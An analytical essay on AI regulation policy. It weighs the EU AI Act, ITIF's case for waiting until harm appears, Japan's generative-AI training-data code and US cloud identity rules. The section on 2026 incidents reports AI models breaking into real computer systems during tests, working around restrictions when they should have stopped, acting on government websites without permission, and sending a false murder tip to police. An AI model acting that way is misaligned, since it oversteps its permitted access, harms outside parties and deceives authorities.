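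Outsiders cannot easily check who employs the experts, because the committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. In its reply, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against corporate influence, because a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission also defended the companies' presence, saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It pointed out that a small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for several of the main standards, including those on risk and quality management.

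The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission. This finding does not establish which companies have the most influence on the drafts.

### How far the Act reaches

Cory calls the EU's habit of extending its rules beyond its borders "regulatory imperialism". Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This is ordinary product law, which few people call imperialism. A Chinese toy maker, for example, also has to meet European rules for the toys it sells in the EU.

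Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. For example, a Dutch employer might send job applications to a recruitment agency in Texas, which runs them through its software there and emails back a ranked list. The Act applies even though nobody has sold any software in Europe, because the employer uses the ranking there. Without this rule, European companies could avoid the Act by sending their high-risk work abroad. The rule creates some uncertainty for foreign firms, which may not know where a customer will use their results. The Act's recitals reduce this uncertainty by narrowing the rule to output that is intended for use in the EU.

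The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that EU digital laws fall disproportionately on American companies even though the laws are formally neutral. One of its examples is the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on a short list of very large platforms, most of them American. The argument applies less well to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which depend on what a system is for, than to its duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, most of which American and Chinese companies train. But the threshold for those duties is an amount of training computation, so a French model that crosses it faces the same duties.

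### Have other countries copied the Act?

If other governments copy the EU's rules, exporters could gain, and they would lose mainly if those governments change the rules they copy. In the invented example of the small American company, suppose two more countries regulate hiring software. If both accept the company's EU paperwork, its €300,000 buys access to three markets, and exporting may become worthwhile. If each requires its own version at the same price, the company would have to pay €900,000.

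In his 2026 testimony, Cory argued that other countries quickly adopt EU digital laws, "often in a more restrictive form", a dynamic he called "copy-and-ratchet". His examples include "risk-based AI regulation modeled on the EU AI Act". He accepted that such laws often have legitimate aims. He also named China as a second source of restrictive ideas and often the first country to regulate a new technology.

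The figures in the testimony cover barriers to digital trade in general. Cory counted 35 countries with barriers to data transfers in 2017 and 62 in 2021, and over the same period the number of rules requiring local data storage rose from 67 to 144. An industry association found 248 digital trade barriers of all kinds in the Asia-Pacific region, 74 of them still in development. These figures support the claim that restrictions on digital trade are spreading, but they provide little evidence about the AI Act, which did not exist in 2021. The testimony names no country that has copied the Act.

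Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung studied the question more closely in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the Act was still a draft. They distinguished a "de facto" effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU because keeping two versions is too much trouble, from a "de jure" effect, in which other governments write similar laws. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act, and that large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to change their products worldwide. Nobody can properly test the forecast about companies yet, because the high-risk duties have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

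The evidence that other countries copy the EU's law is mixed. South Korea is the best example of copying, but it loosened the rules rather than tightening them. Choi, Ko and colleagues, in *Global AI Governance South Korea*, call its AI Basic Act, effective from 22 January 2026, the world's second comprehensive AI law after the EU's. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk one, and it requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, while a breach of the EU's high-risk duties can cost €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

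Japan's 2025 law sets national goals and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but, unlike the EU Act, puts no obligations on developers, according to IGCC's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with EU-style risk categories in December 2024, and a Canadian bill on "high-impact" AI lapsed a month later. The Act clearly influences how governments think about AI, but so far there is little sign of the stricter copies Cory warned about.

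At the January 2026 hearing, nine days before Korea's AI Basic Act was due to take effect, a member of Congress asked Cory about Korea. In the exchange the committee published, he complained about a network bill and a platform bill but did not mention the AI law. His written recommendations do cover AI. They discuss "AI sovereignty", meaning governments' efforts to keep AI under national control through rules on data, cloud services and AI itself. Cory wants Washington to treat restrictive forms of it as the next form of digital protectionism. He says Congress should presume that unique national certifications restrict trade unless they are clearly necessary and proportionate, and the administration should threaten escalating trade measures against rules that target American firms.

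That presumption would put the burden of proof on the regulating country. The EU could probably meet it wherever the Act lets firms assess themselves. Its refusal to accept foreign testing bodies without a treaty would be harder to justify.

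## Should governments wait for harm before regulating AI?

Cory puts the burden of proof on regulators in domestic policy as well as in trade. He would add few new rules until AI causes a problem that existing law cannot handle. This approach works reasonably well for harm that people notice quickly and can correct, but badly when victims cannot tell that an AI system harmed them or when a single failure could do enormous damage.

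### The case for waiting

In his 2020 submission, Cory attacked the precautionary principle, by which he meant requiring companies to prove an innovation safe before deploying it. He wanted existing authorities to regulate particular uses of AI, with a health regulator, for example, handling diagnostic software. Companies would otherwise follow voluntary international standards, and governments would step in when problems appeared.

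Cory thought that people overstated the risks of AI, that it had done virtually no harm so far, and that markets would correct early mistakes and existing law would handle the rest. His colleague Chivot similarly wanted an "innovation principle" to replace the precautionary principle. Daniel Castro, ITIF's vice president, still wanted a pause when EU legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, arguing in ITIF's *EU Clinches Deal on Landmark AI Act* that "fixing technology is usually much easier than fixing bad laws".

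Castro's comparison is only sometimes true. A company can switch off a hosted chatbot in minutes, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The EU did amend the Act less than two years after it took effect, though only just before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

The Act is also less precautionary than Cory's definition suggests. Most software needs no check, and providers of high-risk systems have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, which is much easier than proving the systems safe.

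"Virtually no harm" was an exaggeration even in 2020, because a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Harm from a CV-screening tool is much harder to spot than a crash. A woman whom the tool wrongly rejects learns only that she didn't get an interview. She can't see how it scored anyone else, so she may never complain, and a regulator who waits for complaints may conclude that nothing is wrong. Market pressure to fix the tool is also weak, because the employer chooses it and the applicant suffers from its mistakes.

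### What "risk-based" means

Cory and EU lawmakers both favour "risk-based" regulation, but they mean different things by it. Cory thinks regulators should look at a particular use, find evidence of a problem and respond in proportion. The Act instead sorts uses in advance by how much harm they could do. Hiring software is high-risk under the Act because a bad tool could unfairly keep people out of work, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular product does so.

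Cory's colleagues also objected to the law singling out AI at all. In a report on the draft Act, ITIF defended technology neutrality, the principle that laws should not favour or penalise one set of technologies over another. On this view, if an employer's ranking method is unfair to women, it shouldn't matter whether the method is a neural network or a points system on paper. ITIF accepted special rules where AI creates new risks, but it thought that only machine-learning systems whose workings people cannot interpret create such risks, and that the draft covered far more.

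The final Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote. The Act still covers machine-learning systems that people can interpret, so ITIF's criticism still partly applies. However, an interpretable hiring tool can discriminate for years if nobody has a duty to examine it.

### Japan's code on training data

Cory made a similar case against a Japanese draft code on intellectual property and generative AI in his April 2026 article with Hodan Omaar. Companies that sign up publish descriptions of their models, training data and web crawlers. They also answer questions from copyright holders who are taking or preparing legal action, and from users who notice that an AI's output resembles someone else's work. A company can decline to do any of this if it explains why.

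Cory and Omaar argued that developers of the largest models could not tell whether the training data contained anything "identical or similar" to a given output, because such models learn statistical relationships across huge datasets without retaining detailed records of individual inputs. Companies would also have to keep records, but the guidance described the period only as "within a reasonable range", so they could not tell when they had kept them long enough. Detailed disclosures might reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Cory and Omaar predicted that companies would say compliance was impossible and fill the public register with explanations instead of disclosures.

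The government adopted the code in August and began accepting notifications on 26 October. Five companies filed that day, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, a Japanese news article. Google described its crawlers and safeguards but refused to answer questions about individual web addresses. It said its models do not store the addresses and that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it trained on a particular page. The Japanese company ABEJA also refused because it does not hold the addresses. But SB Intuitions, part of the SoftBank group, agreed to answer such questions to the extent it considers reasonable.

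Cory and Omaar predicted Google's response almost exactly, but they were wrong to say that nobody could comply. A developer can keep a list of the pages it collected even if its model keeps no record of its sources. The adopted code mostly involves checking web addresses against a company's data, which is much easier than searching a dataset for similar pictures. The answer still has limited value because, as the article pointed out, the developer may have removed a page the crawler visited when cleaning the data.

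The article also made the code sound stricter than it is. The adopted version is not legally binding, does not force companies to reveal trade secrets, and gives the government office that runs the register no role in judging the answers. The code could still gain force in other ways. The public consultation drew more than 2,000 responses, and Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Principle Code for Generative AI Part 2* reports that some respondents expected practical consequences if the government considered the code when buying or funding AI.

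Cory usually recommends voluntary rules, but he objected to this one. He did accept parts of it, supporting efforts to honour robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, and to develop watermarks and other tools for tracing where content came from. He wanted Japan to agree any further disclosures with other countries through the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on AI governance.

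### Identity checks for cloud customers

Cory also objects to rules proposed by the US government. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

In comments for ITIF that April, Cory shared the plan's aim but thought spies and criminals would evade it by using stolen payment details, shell companies or accounts that someone else had already verified. Honest customers would have to hand over identity documents, which hackers might steal, and some would move to providers outside the United States. He also objected to triggering reports by the amount of computation used in training, because this would treat every customer above the threshold as a suspect, and an attacker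 could avoid a report by training a model just below it.

This last objection also applies to the EU Act's computation threshold for the most powerful models. But a threshold that misses some models can still be useful if it helps a regulator decide where to look first. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

Cory complained that nearly ten years after declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks, the U.S. government had published little evidence about how attackers used American cloud services. It was fair to ask for that evidence, but reports on large training runs would have supplied some of it. A government that must prove a threat before collecting information about it may be unable to prove it. President Trump repealed the order that called for the reports in January 2025, before anyone could find out whether they were useful.

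The comments also show that Cory would accept some regulation. He wanted extra duties for cloud companies that did too little on security and broad exemptions for those with good security. He also asked for clearer legal protection for companies that share information about attacks. If the government went ahead anyway, he wanted it to set criteria in advance for judging whether the scheme worked.

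### What safety researchers told the Commission in 2020

No AI safety organisation appears to have answered Cory by name. But two groups of researchers replied to the same consultation in June 2020, and both supported independent testing before sale, which he opposed.

Belfield and colleagues, the Cambridge-led group, compared AI with bridges and power stations, whose builders must meet strict requirements in advance. They argued that it made little sense to hold an AI system that runs a power station to a lower standard than the station itself. They thought existing law could not deal adequately with discrimination, security and other concerns. They also distrusted self-assessment, because developers are often not experts in the harm their products can do, and cited the failure of Volkswagen's and Boeing's own checks. The final Act requires an assessment before sale, which disappointed Cory,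 but lets most providers of high-risk systems do it themselves, which disappointed Belfield's group.

The other reply was the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The centre, then part of Oxford University, agreed with Cory that methods for testing AI were poor. It quoted a RAND study that found them "nowhere close" to ensuring safety. Cory saw this as a reason not to require testing, while the centre wanted the EU to fund research into better methods.

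The centre also saw a commercial danger in waiting. The public reaction to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident contributed to a long slowdown in American nuclear power. A serious AI accident could likewise hurt the industry more than the cost of prevention would.

Its main objection to the white paper was that the proposed test for high-risk uses asked whether significant risks were "likely" to arise, when catastrophes are usually unlikely. Suppose that 100 AI systems control dangerous equipment, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that costs €100 billion (all numbers are invented). The expected cost is €1 billion a year. But there is about a 90 percent chance that a decade passes without an accident, in which case a regulator who goes by past harm would see a perfect safety record. The final Act defines risk by both probability and severity, which deals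 with this objection.

Cory could fairly reply that nobody knows these probabilities, and that a large enough imaginary disaster would justify almost any rule. Societies have also learned from accidents. The centre's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices. Prices soon recovered, partly because of automatic trading halts that regulators had introduced after the crash of 1987. Waiting worked in that case because the damage was reversible. The centre pointed out that the damage from a similar failure in defence or cybersecurity might be permanent.

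### Why general-purpose models are harder to leave alone

The case against waiting is strongest for the most powerful general-purpose models, because a company that releases one does not pay for all the harm it could cause. Suppose a safety test costs €5 million and would remove a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs the public €2 billion. The test is worth €20 million to the public. But even if the developer is liable for all the damage, if it would go bankrupt after losing €200 million, the test saves it only €2 million on average, so it has no financial reason to run the test.

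This argument depends on the test working. If it catches only one dangerous fault in ten, its value to the public falls to €2 million, less than the test costs. Cory's doubts about testing are therefore important, and they are a better objection than his claim that the risks are overstated.

His preferred system of sector regulators also has a gap. The same chatbot can advise a patient, rank job applicants and help someone write malicious code. A health regulator can deal with the first use and an employment authority with the second, but neither has any reason to examine the underlying model, where the fault may lie. For this reason, Belfield and colleagues wanted the requirements to cover suppliers of "multi-purpose" AI components in 2020. The Centre for the Governance of AI also feared that systems with general abilities would slip between sectors, and mentioned GPT-3, a language model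 that OpenAI had just announced. The Act fills the gap by making the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

Voluntary standards could cover them too, but companies can change their minds. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, noted in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive had told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months after that testimony, the company was lobbying against a California bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review duties on the largest developers. The institute also thinks that concerns about catastrophe have drawn attention away from the harm AI is already doing and brought governments closer to the companies.

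### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real computer systems during pre-release security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic judged that the models had stayed within the exercises it gave them, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden what they did. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

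In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without permission, including some US government sites. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, Fortune reported, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

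Cory could point out that the damage was small and that the company found the problem, published it and changed its procedures without a regulator ordering it to. However, the police complained that they had heard about the false tip only after two months. Waiting for harm works only if someone notices and reports it, and in this case the company that caused the harm was also in charge of looking for it.

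The incidents are also a problem for supporters of testing before release, because the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during such testing. Belfield and colleagues warned in 2020 that high-risk systems could do unacceptable harm at the trial stage, and wanted independent centres to help coordinate trials. The Act might not have brought the Philadelphia case to light. Its reporting duty covers serious incidents, such as deaths and major disruption to infrastructure, and probably doesn't cover a tip that ended up in a spam folder.

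### Washington stops waiting

In the April article on Japan, Cory and Omaar wrote that the United States was "still firmly on the side of light-touch, pro-innovation AI governance". They were mainly discussing copyright, but their claim was about AI governance in general, and it was out of date within seven weeks.

At first the government seemed to prove them right. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars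 Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

The department later let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, and both models were available again by 1 July. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, called the order the pre-clearance regime that the White House had just disclaimed, with even less process.

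Cory argued in 2024 that cloud providers could not easily tell foreign customers from American ones, and Anthropic's difficulty in doing so showed he was right about the practical problem. But without a system for telling them apart, the government also had no narrower option that Anthropic could carry out quickly. The episode weakens the assumption that a government without advance rules will not intervene. An alarmed government will use whatever law it has, and companies may find that harder to plan for than a known procedure, though this does not show that the EU's procedure is the right one.

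Japan is also moving away from the light approach that Cory praised. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the country's AI law and require providers of advanced AI services to guard against cyberattacks. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) links the plan to a rise in attacks that use AI. Japan began with a permissive law and is tightening it after a problem appeared, which is close to what Cory recommends. Waiting for a problem before tightening the law is reasonable if the early attacks are small enough to learn from.

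### Rejecting the Act without trusting the companies

Nick Clegg, a former president of global affairs at Meta who now works for an investment firm, dislikes the Act as much as Cory does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* that Clegg called it a "dog's dinner" in a talk in September. Clegg said that the Commission had proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and that legislators then added rules for generative AI when they should have asked whether they needed a different law.

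Yet Clegg also said that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "not going to work". He wants every company to meet minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability, though he doesn't necessarily want tests before release. An outside body could, for example, audit models already in use and publish its findings. That would avoid the one-off test before sale that Cory objected to in 2020, but no company could opt out by publishing an explanation, as Google did in Japan.
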